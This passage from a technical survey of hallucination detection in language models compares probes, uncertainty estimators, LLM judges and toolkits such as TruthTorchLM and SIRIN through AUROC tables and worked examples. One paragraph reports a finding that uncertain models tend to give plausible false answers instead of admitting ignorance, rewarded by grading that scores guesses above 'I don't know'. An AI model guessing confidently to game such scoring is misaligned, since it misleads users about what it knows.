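Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation. SAPLMA's classifier has about 1.1 million weights, roughly one for every 6,000 in a 7-billion-parameter generator, and it runs once per statement. The generator already produces the classifier's input while writing the answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenHalDet* that obtaining the evidence often accounts for most of a detector's computation, so reusing this input is a considerable saving. LoRA adapters also add little computation, but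 they can change what the generator writes. Obeso and colleagues penalised such changes during training, which kept the output close to the original and still gave an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

LARS can score answers from a model offered only as an online service, as long as the service returns token probabilities. Alternatively, the finished text can be run through an open model and checked with a probe on that model. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's answers. But the second model has to process the whole text, so this takes more compute than using a probe inside the generator.

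## Libraries that combine the methods, and the gaps that remain

A company can check its chatbot's answer about a warranty against the product manual, but it has no document for checking the answer to a general question. An uncertainty method can score that answer, although several of the best ones need token probabilities, which the model's provider may not return. A trained probe needs hidden states and usually labelled answers too. No single method works for all of these questions, so several groups have built libraries that offer more than one.

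A shared library also makes comparisons more reliable. Parchiev and colleagues point out that separately released detectors differ in data format, configuration, access and test procedure. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.80 for semantic entropy and another reports 0.85 for a probe, the difference may come from different generators, questions or labels. Running both detectors on the same answers with the same labels rules out those explanations.

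In the published version of the TruthTorchLM paper, Yaldiz and colleagues advise users to first rule out methods that require documents, labels, token probabilities or time for repeated sampling that their application lacks. They then recommend testing the remaining methods on data from the application. They also note that averaging several calibrated scores can work better than using any one of them, a point they take from earlier research and don't test themselves.

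### TruthTorchLM

TruthTorchLM combines generation and detection in one function call, `generate_with_truth_value`. The user supplies a conversation, a model and a list of detectors, and the function returns the model's reply with one truth value per detector. The model can run on the user's machine through Hugging Face's software, or on a provider's servers through LiteLLM, a package that gives many online services the same interface. For the Sibelius question, if the list contained LARS, stated confidence and SelfDetection with five rephrased questions, the function would return "seven" and three truth values.

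Yaldiz and colleagues classify 18 of the library's detectors. Ten need only text, five need token probabilities and three need internal states. Only two use outside evidence (MiniCheck and the Google-based check), and two are trained on labels (LARS and SAPLMA). They advertise more than 30 detectors in the documentation for version 0.1.19 but name 25, counting two versions each of eccentricity and the degree matrix.

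A few of the detectors use other language models. CrossExamination uses one model to generate questions for another about its answer, and MultiLLMCollab uses several models to look for gaps in the generator's knowledge. These methods need no documents, but they aren't pure uncertainty methods, because the other models may contain information that the generator lacks.

Raw truth values from different detectors aren't comparable, so the library can map them onto a common scale. In the documentation's example, the user attaches isotonic regression to each detector and runs all of them on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. Suppose answers with a semantic entropy near 0.80 are right 60% of the time, and answers with a log probability near −1.02 are right 40% of the time. A new answer with both scores gets 0.6 for its semantic entropy and 0.4 for its log probability,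 which the user can average to 0.5. The function returns a normalised value even if the user skips this calibration, but the documentation warns that the value is then meaningless.

### Turning claims into questions

Semantic entropy, LARS and most of the other detectors score an answer to a question. A claim taken from a biography has no question attached, so TruthTorchLM includes three wrappers that adapt these detectors to claims. One of them writes questions:

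1. A language model splits the long answer into claims. For the biography of Andrew Shue, one claim is that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club* in 1985.
2. A language model writes questions about the claim, such as "Which role did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?"
3. The generator answers these questions, and an entailment model compares the new answers with the claim.
4. The chosen detectors score the short answers, which gives the claim its truth value.

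The wording of the question can affect the result. "Which role did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?" implies that he was in the film, so a generator may repeat the mistaken answer "Andrew Clark" with confidence. "Who played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*?" doesn't contain the error, and a generator that has learned the film's cast would answer "Emilio Estevez". The documentation's example uses two questions per claim, which makes it more likely that at least one is neutral.

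The library also has checks made for claims. One check generates several questions for each claim, collects several answers to each, and tests whether the answers entail the claim. With the example settings of three questions and two answers per question, the 25 claims about Shue require 150 new answers. Generating that many may be acceptable in research but would be slow in a chatbot.

Splitting also affects the error count. The biography falsely states that Shue starred in *Mallrats* alongside Jason Lee and Jeremy London. The library turns this sentence into three claims, one for the film and one for each co-star, so a single invention counts as three errors in an evaluation. Another two of the 25 claims describe his wife's profession rather than him.

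### What the TruthTorchLM experiments found

Yaldiz and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and on biographies of 50 people. The biographies by LLaMA-3-8B contained 1,764 claims, and those by GPT-4o-mini contained 1,290. A language model graded the short answers against reference answers. No references exist for the biographies, so SAFE labelled those claims using Google searches. The table gives the AUROC of nine of the 16 detectors.

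| Detector | TriviaQA, LLaMA | GSM8K, LLaMA | Biographies, LLaMA | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, GPT | Biographies, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
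| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| Google-based check | 0.672 | – | – | 0.779 | – | – |
| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.933 | 0.671 |
| Attention score | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.644 | – | – | – |

In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, LARS and SAPLMA, the two detectors trained on labels, did best on LLaMA's short answers. The paper doesn't specify their training data. If that data resembled the test questions, their lead would be smaller on an unfamiliar task. Among the detectors that don't use labels, Yaldiz and colleagues rank SAR best on TriviaQA with LLaMA. SAR does have the highest PRR, but eccentricity has a slightly higher AUROC.

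Results also depend on the generator. On arithmetic, MultiLLMCollab had the highest AUROC in the GPT-4o-mini experiments (0.933) but only 0.689 with LLaMA. Stated confidence also performed better on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini than with LLaMA.

Most detectors did worse on biographies than on TriviaQA. With LLaMA, the AUROC of LARS fell from 0.861 to 0.677, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.799 to 0.682. Stated confidence, which needs the least computation of the detectors in the table, had the highest AUROC on biographies with both generators. The gaps between detectors also narrowed, with AUROC for LLaMA ranging from 0.523 to 0.861 on TriviaQA but only from 0.636 to 0.698 on biographies.

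The wrapper may explain part of this. The attention score was close to guessing on short answers but rose to 0.644 on biographies. If the wrapper's comparison between new answers and claims is informative by itself, it could improve a weak detector, and because all the detectors would benefit from it, their scores would become more similar. Mistakes in SAFE's labels would also make the scores more similar by lowering those of the better detectors.

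The library includes MiniCheck, but the results do not cover it. The only results for methods that use outside evidence are from the Google-based check on TriviaQA. TriviaQA supplies evidence documents with its questions, so MiniCheck could have checked the answers against those. Users can compare methods based on evidence, uncertainty and training on the same answers, but the library's experiments mainly compare the last two.

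### SIRIN

SIRIN, an open-source toolkit from the AI laboratory of the Russian company Sber, tests only whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text, so it doesn't assess answers given without one. Each detector takes the text, the question and the answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1, a label, and sometimes evidence such as marked spans or a judge's explanation.

The toolkit also offers answerability checks, which run before the generator writes anything. They receive only the text and the question and estimate whether the text contains enough information for an answer. For example, the document that gives the number of Sibelius's symphonies and the date of *Tapiola* contains enough to answer a question about the number, but not one about the date of the last symphony. If a check flags a question as unanswerable, the system can search for another document before the generator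 produces an unsupported answer.

The library by Parchiev and colleagues includes trained probes, judges and 38 uncertainty estimators from LM-Polygraph. A user without access to the generator's internal states can run the finished text through an open model and apply a probe to that model's states, or use a judge that needs only the text. The software collects hidden states, attention weights and token probabilities in one pass through the model, so a probe that uses all of them takes little more computation than a probe that uses one. It can also split an answer into sentences, fixed-size pieces or claims and apply a detector made for whole answers to each part.

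The next table gives AUROC on the three RAGTruth tasks and on SQuAD 2.0, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about short passages. The first four score columns concern faithfulness, and the last concerns answerability.

| Detector | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, data-to-text | SQuAD 2.0, faithfulness | SQuAD 2.0, answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.753 | 0.879 |
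| Decision-tree probe (CatBoost) | 0.879 | 0.765 | 0.853 | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 | 0.737 | 0.500 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.777 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, untrained | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.636 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, trained | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, untrained | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.846 | 0.913 |
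| Combined uncertainty score | – | – | – | 0.690 | 0.578 |

The trained Qwen3-4B judge did best in every column. Without training, the same model was among the weaker detectors of unfaithful answers, so the labelled examples account for most of its success. The best probe and the untrained GPT-5.4-mini judge were within 0.015 of each other on each RAGTruth task. The probes used hidden states from Qwen3-4B, although other models had written the answers. RAGTruth has no uncertainty results because a substitute model's uncertainty is a poor match for the original generator's. On SQuAD 2.0, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, so the uncertainty methods could use its probabilities, but they did worse than every detector except the untrained Qwen3-4B judge.

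Parchiev and colleagues conclude that probes suit users with few labels and trained judges suit users with many. The results fit the claim about trained judges, but the claim about probes rests on earlier work because none of the tables varies the number of labels.

DeBERTa's F1 of 0.783 on data-to-text is misleading, because its AUROC was 0.490, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that flags every answer would get the same F1 if 64% of the answers contained an error, so DeBERTa may have flagged nearly everything.

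Combining scores of the same kind brought little or no gain in the experiments. On SQuAD 2.0, the best single uncertainty method, mean token entropy, scored 0.674 for faithfulness, and merging it with others raised this to 0.690. An ensemble of probes that added attention features to hidden states scored 0.740, compared with 0.784 for the decision-tree probe alone. Similar signals tend to fail on the same answers, so combining them adds little. Combining evidence, uncertainty and probes might help more, but Parchiev and colleagues report no results for this.

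#### Marking spans on PsiloQA

PsiloQA contains answers in several languages, with the hallucinated spans marked. Parchiev and colleagues used the English part to test whether detectors could identify exactly which characters were hallucinated. The trained Qwen3-4B judge had the highest F1, 0.748, compared with 0.732 for the best probe and 0.724 for the untrained GPT-5.4-mini judge.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because marking every character as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 0.68. This estimate comes from the untrained Qwen3-4B judge, which had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and an average precision of 0.513. A detector that can't rank at all has an average precision about equal to the share of characters inside hallucinated spans, so that share must be roughly half.

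The detectors differ more clearly in intersection over union, which divides the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotation by the number marked by either. The trained judge reached 0.693 and the best probe 0.612. A user who wants to highlight errors would notice this difference more than the small gap in F1.

### SIRIN as a filter for an assistant's memory

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts from past conversations and retrieves them to answer questions. If it misreads what it stored, it can confidently contradict something the user told it. Parchiev and colleagues placed two gates around SimpleMem, one such memory system. The answerability gate stopped questions when the retrieved memories didn't contain the answer, and the faithfulness gate withheld answers that the memories didn't support. The team tested this setup on 476 questions from the LongMemEval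 benchmark, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing all the answers.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge for both gates, the accuracy of the answers users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but 35.9% of the questions went unanswered. This accuracy improves whenever a system withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the number of answers withheld matters too. The next table shows the outcomes per 100 questions.

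| Gates | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy on served answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62.4% |
| Faithfulness only, judge | 55 | 25 | 20 | 68.8% |
| Faithfulness only, probe | 57 | 23 | 20 | 71.7% |
| Perfect choice of 20 answers to withhold | 62 | 18 | 20 | 78.0% |
| Both gates, probe | 51 | 16 | 33 | 76.8% |
| Both gates, judge | 51 | 13 | 36 | 79.3% |

The two judge gates prevented about 24 wrong answers but also lost about 12 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good, so it probably suits an assistant that handles medical appointments better than one that recommends films. At equal coverage, the probe's faithfulness gate achieved 60% of the possible improvement, compared with 41% for the judge's.

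The result is somewhat optimistic because Parchiev and colleagues set the cut-off by ranking the test questions and withholding the worst fifth at each gate, while a deployed system has to choose its threshold before it sees the questions. They also report that unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%, but they measured this with the same labels they used to train the probe. They describe the gates as adding no computation for generation, but this leaves out the computation for the detectors.

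A second experiment used an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to measure unfaithfulness, and repeated the test on 500 questions with two other memory systems, Mem0 and LightMem. Using both judge gates raised accuracy from 37.8% to 51.0% on Mem0 and from 50.2% to 64.5% on LightMem. The faithfulness gate alone reduced unfaithfulness, as measured by Claude Sonnet 5, by about a third, to 23.2% on Mem0 and 22.1% on LightMem.

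The probe did less well on LightMem. It detected unfaithful answers with an AUROC of 0.844, but its faithfulness gate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.0%. An answer can be faithful to a memory that is wrong or out of date, so a gate that accurately filters out unfaithful answers can still let incorrect ones through.

### Coverage of seven libraries

The next table shows what each library covers.

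| Library | Supplied documents | Search | Uncertainty | Trained probes | Claims or spans | Text-only APIs | Calibration | Built-in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | yes | Wikipedia | none listed | none listed | chunks of text | yes | none listed | none listed |
| RAGAS | yes | – | no | no | statements | yes | – | – |
| LettuceDetect | yes | – | no | no | spans | yes | – | – |
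| LM-Polygraph | no | no | yes | density methods only | claims | some methods | yes | yes |
| UQLM | no | no | yes | no | claims | yes | example notebook | tuning on known answers |
| TruthTorchLM | yes | Google | yes | yes | claims | yes | yes | yes |
| SIRIN | yes | no | yes | yes | both | judges | yes | yes |

The entries for LM-Polygraph come from the documentation for version 0.5.0 and the benchmark paper by Vashurin and colleagues. The UQLM entries come from the documentation for version 0.6.8, and the SIRIN entries come from its paper. The entries for RAGAS and LettuceDetect rely mainly on Parchiev and colleagues' comparison of toolkits. A dash marks a feature that this comparison doesn't include. "Built-in evaluation" means tools for testing detectors against labels, whereas RAGAS uses its detectors to evaluate RAG systems.

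The entries for Guardrails AI follow the company's list of validators, *The Guardrails Hub*, which contained 65 validators in November 2026. Three of them compare an answer with supplied sources, using embeddings (numerical representations of text), an entailment model or a language model. The language-model version splits the answer into chunks, finds the source passages with the closest embeddings and asks the model whether they support each chunk. Guardrails AI's *Wiki Provenance* describes a validator that retrieves text from Wikipedia and has another language model compare the answer with it.

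Guardrails AI also compares such checks in its *AI Guardrails Index*. The company's own language-model check came first with a score of 0.766, followed by MiniCheck with 0.752. This small lead comes from the vendor's own test, and the listed response time for the company's check is about six times MiniCheck's.

A library with a "yes" in two columns may not let a user combine those features. For example, LM-Polygraph has methods for claims and methods for text-only services, but none of its nine black-box methods works on claims. To score claims from a text-only service, a user would need UQLM, TruthTorchLM, or a judge applied through SIRIN. None of the seven libraries documents a way to combine web search with exact character spans.

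TruthTorchLM is the only library with an entry in every column, but it has only one entailment classifier and one search method for outside evidence. It also scores claims without marking the exact words that are wrong. SIRIN offers more kinds of judges and probes and marks the wrong spans, but the user has to supply the text to check against.

Parchiev and colleagues, who present SIRIN, write that no existing toolkit combines probes, judges and uncertainty methods behind one interface with answerability checks, span marking and a web page for inspection. Their comparison omits TruthTorchLM, which had combined document checks, uncertainty methods and trained detectors a year earlier. Their claim could still be true because their list includes other features, but SIRIN is less new than their comparison suggests.

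### Gaps that remain

The clearest gap is in handling sources that conflict. Suppose one retrieved page dates Sibelius's last symphony to 1924 and another to 1926. MiniCheck keeps the highest score from any document, so it accepts either date. SIRIN can score an answer against separate pieces of the text and show the user which pieces support it, but it then merges the scores into one number. If the two pages give 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5, the same as for two pages that barely mention the subject. The maximum is 0.95, which also hides the disagreement. None of the seven libraries has a documented verdict for sources that disagree.

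Uncertainty methods can't be relied on to fill this gap. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports experiments that placed correct or misleading information in the prompt. Correct information made answers more accurate and more confident, but misleading information often produced wrong answers with high confidence. If the generator relies on the page with the wrong date, it may give 1926 in every repeated answer. A probe that uses token uncertainty to select which hidden states to read did improve detection, so the internal states may contain signs of error that the confidence score misses.

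These libraries only partly cover tool-using agents. An agent works in several steps, such as searching, running code and writing files, and a mistake in one step can cause errors in later ones. SIRIN's memory gates cover the retrieval of stored facts, and TruthTorchLM accepts earlier turns of a conversation as input, but both still score the text of an answer. If an agent opens the wrong page, finds 1926 there and reports it accurately, a faithfulness check will pass the answer. To catch the mistake, a detector would have to judge the decision to use that page. The documented methods of these libraries don't score the choice of a tool or a whole sequence of actions.

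Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and none of the libraries comes with published tests of detectors on such chains. Sequence probability penalizes length so heavily that a chain of 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of about two in a billion. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single wrong step. Splitting the chain into claims is also risky, because a model may write a false claim such as "perhaps it was 1926" and correct it two sentences later, before giving the right answer. Methods that sample repeated answers would have to generate a full chain each time. Users can score only the final answer with the existing tools, but this discards any useful information in the reasoning.

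The libraries cover languages other than English unevenly. LM-Polygraph's benchmark includes biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and LettuceDetect has models for several European and Asian languages. But Guardrails AI lists only English in its language filter, and TruthTorchLM's published tests use English questions. Parchiev and colleagues trained SIRIN's detectors on English and haven't validated them in other languages.

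Even methods that need no training can depend on English. TruthTorchLM's example code uses an entailment model trained on English sentence pairs. If such a model fails to detect that two Finnish answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy counts them as different. In the earlier example of ten answers about Sibelius's symphonies, treating each wording as a separate meaning raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28, even though the answers are unchanged.

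In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) introduced PsiloQA, a multilingual dataset. They report that detectors trained on it generalise across languages and that it was much cheaper to produce than human-annotated data. To address this gap, SIRIN could be tested on PsiloQA's remaining languages without new annotation.

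## Does high uncertainty mean hallucination?

Users who have neither a source document nor a trained probe can usually only use an uncertainty score. The score helps only if the generator tends to be less certain when it is wrong, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

Kang and colleagues base their case for uncertainty on a distinction from statistics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, for example because it has several good answers, and no amount of data removes it. For a classifier with weights w, trained on data D, the two add up to the total:

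H(y | x, D) = average over w of H(y | x, w) + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the entropy of the prediction y for an input x. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which remains however precisely the data determine the weights. The second term, the epistemic part, measures how much the prediction varies across plausible weights. Kang and colleagues link hallucination to this part because a model that has to answer without knowledge is more likely to invent something.

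A library that samples ten answers from one trained model can't calculate the two terms separately, because it has only one set of weights. Suppose a user asks for any one of Sibelius's seven symphonies. A model that names each of them equally often has a semantic entropy of ln 7, or 1.95 nats, although every answer is right. A model that guesses evenly among seven years for the date of the last symphony has the same entropy, but at least six of the seven guesses are wrong. Semantic clustering solves only part of this problem, because it merges different wordings of one answer but still has to separate different correct answers, such as the First Symphony and the Second.

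The other objection is that uncertainty methods miss learned falsehoods, because the model repeats them in every sample. Defenders can reply that the methods are still useful for catching guesses. In the UQLM experiments, for instance, withholding low-confidence answers more than doubled accuracy on NQ-Open, although 37% of the remaining answers were wrong.

A model's wording can also hide its uncertainty. Kang and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the finding that uncertain models tend to give plausible false answers instead of admitting that they don't know. Grading can encourage this if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. The guess may sound confident, but sampling the model repeatedly can still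 reveal its uncertainty.

### Testing 46 estimators on four tasks

Most earlier studies compared uncertainty scores with general measures of answer quality, but Agnimo and colleagues compared them with labels for particular kinds of hallucination. They ran LM-Polygraph's implementations of 46 estimators on answers from three open chat models from 2023 (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B). They chose these models because RAGTruth has human labels only for answers by six models, of which these were the small open ones.

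On RAGTruth, an answer counts as an error if the annotators marked any span in it. The other three tasks come from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues. It uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should have learned in training, and an LLM judge, here Llama 3.1 70B, labels the answers.

- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages. Agnimo and colleagues left out the answers in which the model declined to reply.
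- LongWiki asks for long answers. A language model splits them into claims, and the judge compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. The model passes if it rejects the premise and fails if it accepts it.

The LongWiki score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number that are supported. If s of m claims are supported, precision is s/m, recall is s/32, capped at 1, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with an F1 below 0.5 counts as an error, so an entirely true answer can fail because it is short. For example, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, which gives an F1 of 0.48. There is no obvious reason why an uncertainty score would flag such an answer.

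The three models also got 86% to 93% of the scored PreciseWikiQA answers wrong and accepted the invented premise in 83% to 96% of cases. Llama 2 7B rejected it in only 72 of 2,000 cases. These tasks therefore test whether a detector can pick out a few good answers among many bad ones, while in most applications it needs to find the few bad ones.

### AUROC by task

The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three models, for ten of the 46 estimators. CocoaMSP combines MSP with the disagreement among sampled answers. The last three rows are for comparison. One counts the tokens in the answer, and the other two use AlignScore, the entailment classifier, one with a reference text and the other with the relevant Wikipedia page.

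| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree matrix (entailment) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degree matrix (contradiction) | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
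| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore, reference text | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| AlignScore, Wikipedia page | – | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |

Uncertainty predicted hallucination best on PreciseWikiQA, where the 46 estimators scored between 0.31 and 0.75. Scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.69 on RAGTruth, 0.40 to 0.65 on LongWiki and 0.30 to 0.73 on NonExistentRefusal. Measures of agreement among repeated answers, such as the degree matrix, were among the best on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki but did little better than guessing, or worse, on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal.

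On RAGTruth, 34 of the 46 estimators averaged below 0.5, so they tended to assign lower uncertainty to faulty answers than to sound ones. Weak results are understandable because uncertainty depends on what the generator learned in training, whereas RAGTruth's labels depend on what the document contains. A generator may have low uncertainty about a true date it learned in training, but an annotator should still mark the date if it isn't in the document. Uncertainty methods were also poor at recognising unfaithful answers in SIRIN's tests on SQuAD 2.0.

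The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On RAGTruth, MSP had an AUROC of 0.76 with Mistral 7B but only 0.53 with Llama 2 7B. P(True) was close to guessing with those two models but reached 0.63 with Llama 2 13B.

### Comparison with answer length

Counting tokens requires no knowledge of the generator, yet it matched the best estimator on RAGTruth. Across all twelve combinations of task and model, the token count averaged 0.62, compared with 0.67 for CCP, the best estimator, and 0.55 for semantic entropy.

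Longer answers in RAGTruth are more likely to contain errors. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained an error, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. This is partly because one marked span is enough for the whole answer to be labelled an error. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing such a span, a two-sentence answer would be labelled an error 19% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 65% of the time.

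MSP benefits from this because it penalises length. Perplexity corrects for length, and its AUROC is 0.20 lower than MSP's on RAGTruth and 0.24 lower on NonExistentRefusal. The gap is widest for Llama 2 13B on NonExistentRefusal, where the token count scores 0.87, MSP 0.76 and perplexity 0.25. An AUROC of 0.25 means that in three out of four pairs, the answer that accepted the invented premise had the lower perplexity, so the model was more certain of it per token.

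To separate uncertainty from length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth answers into five groups by length. Within each group, token count detected hallucinations about as well as guessing. MSP and CCP still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group with Mistral 7B, but they fell to about 0.5 or below with both Llama models. This suggests that MSP and CCP measured something besides length for Mistral, while much of MSP's apparent success on RAGTruth with the Llama models probably came from length.

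The attention score needs the same caution. It adds up contributions from all tokens, and its ranking of the answers correlates with token count at 0.61. On LongWiki, both score slightly below 0.5. Length can't help there because nearly all of Llama 2 13B's answers (99.45%) stop at the 256-token limit.

### Comparison with AlignScore

AlignScore had access to evidence, which gave it the clearest advantage on PreciseWikiQA. With the relevant Wikipedia page, it reached 0.81, against 0.75 for the best uncertainty estimators. It reached 0.90 when used to test how well the answer covered the reference answer, but a checker in ordinary use doesn't have the reference answer. On RAGTruth and LongWiki, it led the best estimator by only 0.02.

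NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, so there is no page to use as evidence. AlignScore compared answers with a standard refusal text instead and scored 0.66, below CCP's 0.73.

This comparison probably understates the value of evidence, because AlignScore dates from 2023 and several newer checkers have beaten it. But Agnimo and colleagues supplied the right page, so the comparison leaves out the work of finding it.

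### Stability of the rankings

No estimator did well everywhere. CCP and CocoaMSP came closest, with high averages and fairly steady ranks. But they order the answers much as MSP does, with correlations of at least 0.78 among the three, and MSP takes less computation. A user would have to check whether CCP or CocoaMSP improves results enough to justify the extra computation.

Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of estimator pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the model fixed and the task changed, the average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13. About 55% of the pairs kept their order, and 50% would be chance. Changing the model and keeping the task did less damage:

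| Task | Average τ between models |
|---|---|
| LongWiki | 0.71 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 |
| RAGTruth | 0.34 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 |

Replacing the judge with Qwen2.5 72B hardly affected the rankings on the HalluLens tasks, so the choice between these two judges doesn't explain the differences.

The lowest-ranked uncertainty estimators varied less across the 12 combinations than the highest-ranked ones. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst in 10 of the 12. Both measure how unusual the hidden states are, but Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because the generator produces it in the same way as its other answers.

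### Errors made with high confidence

The results show that uncertainty often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, but they don't show how many errors a model makes while it is certain. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) measures this for errors on facts that the model demonstrably knew, using small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

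1. They asked each question directly and kept those that the model consistently answered correctly.
2. They asked the same questions again with harmless changes to the prompt and collected the wrong answers.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, or by semantic entropy.
4. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of each, and counted the wrong answers above it.

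Even the best single threshold would have missed between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. This range doesn't apply to hallucinations in general, because the study left out questions the model didn't know the answer to and provoked the errors with altered prompts. It also doesn't cover learned falsehoods.

The confident errors were more likely than errors in general to recur when the prompt changed. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Rephrasing the question, as SelfDetection does, may therefore leave many of them unchanged.

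Training a model to follow instructions appeared to make it more certain of its errors. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. A model can be uncertain even when its wording doesn't show it, but if training also raises the probability of the chosen answer, a detector has less of that uncertainty to measure. A larger model didn't help either, since Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

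#### Evidence from newer models

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how a model can be certain and wrong about something it knows. One of their examples is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there. In their theory, a frequent association like this one competes with the rarer one that the question calls for:

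P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct one

If the misleading association were nine times as frequent, the model would give the wrong answer at least about 90% of the time. At 90%, semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, less than half the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. The experiments record the models' answers but don't test the predicted probabilities.

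Recent models did make such mistakes in those experiments. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues also asked models to tell apart similar scientists using one decisive fact. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The researchers designed the questions to trick the models, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

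*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how confident newer models were when they judged other models' answers. With GPT-6 Luna and especially GPT-6 Sol, wrong verdicts, like right ones, were most common in the highest confidence range. With Clef, only 10% of wrong verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For every model tested, accuracy at a given confidence also depended on the type of hallucination. Confidence in a verdict may behave differently from a generator's uncertainty about its own answer, but these results suggest that newer models still make confident errors and that some are much less prone to them than others.

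### Which errors uncertainty catches

Uncertainty is most useful for catching guesses at short facts, and most of the estimators did better than chance on PreciseWikiQA.

High uncertainty is a less reliable sign of hallucination when answers are based on a document, and its reliability depends on the kind of error. Agnimo and colleagues separated RAGTruth answers that conflicted with the source from those that added unsupported information. For each of the three models, the best estimator reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75 on conflicts, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on unsupported additions. Both ranges are slightly optimistic because the best of 45 estimators was chosen after seeing the results. The difference may arise because a document that states the right value draws some probability away from a conflicting one, but offers no alternative to an added detail.

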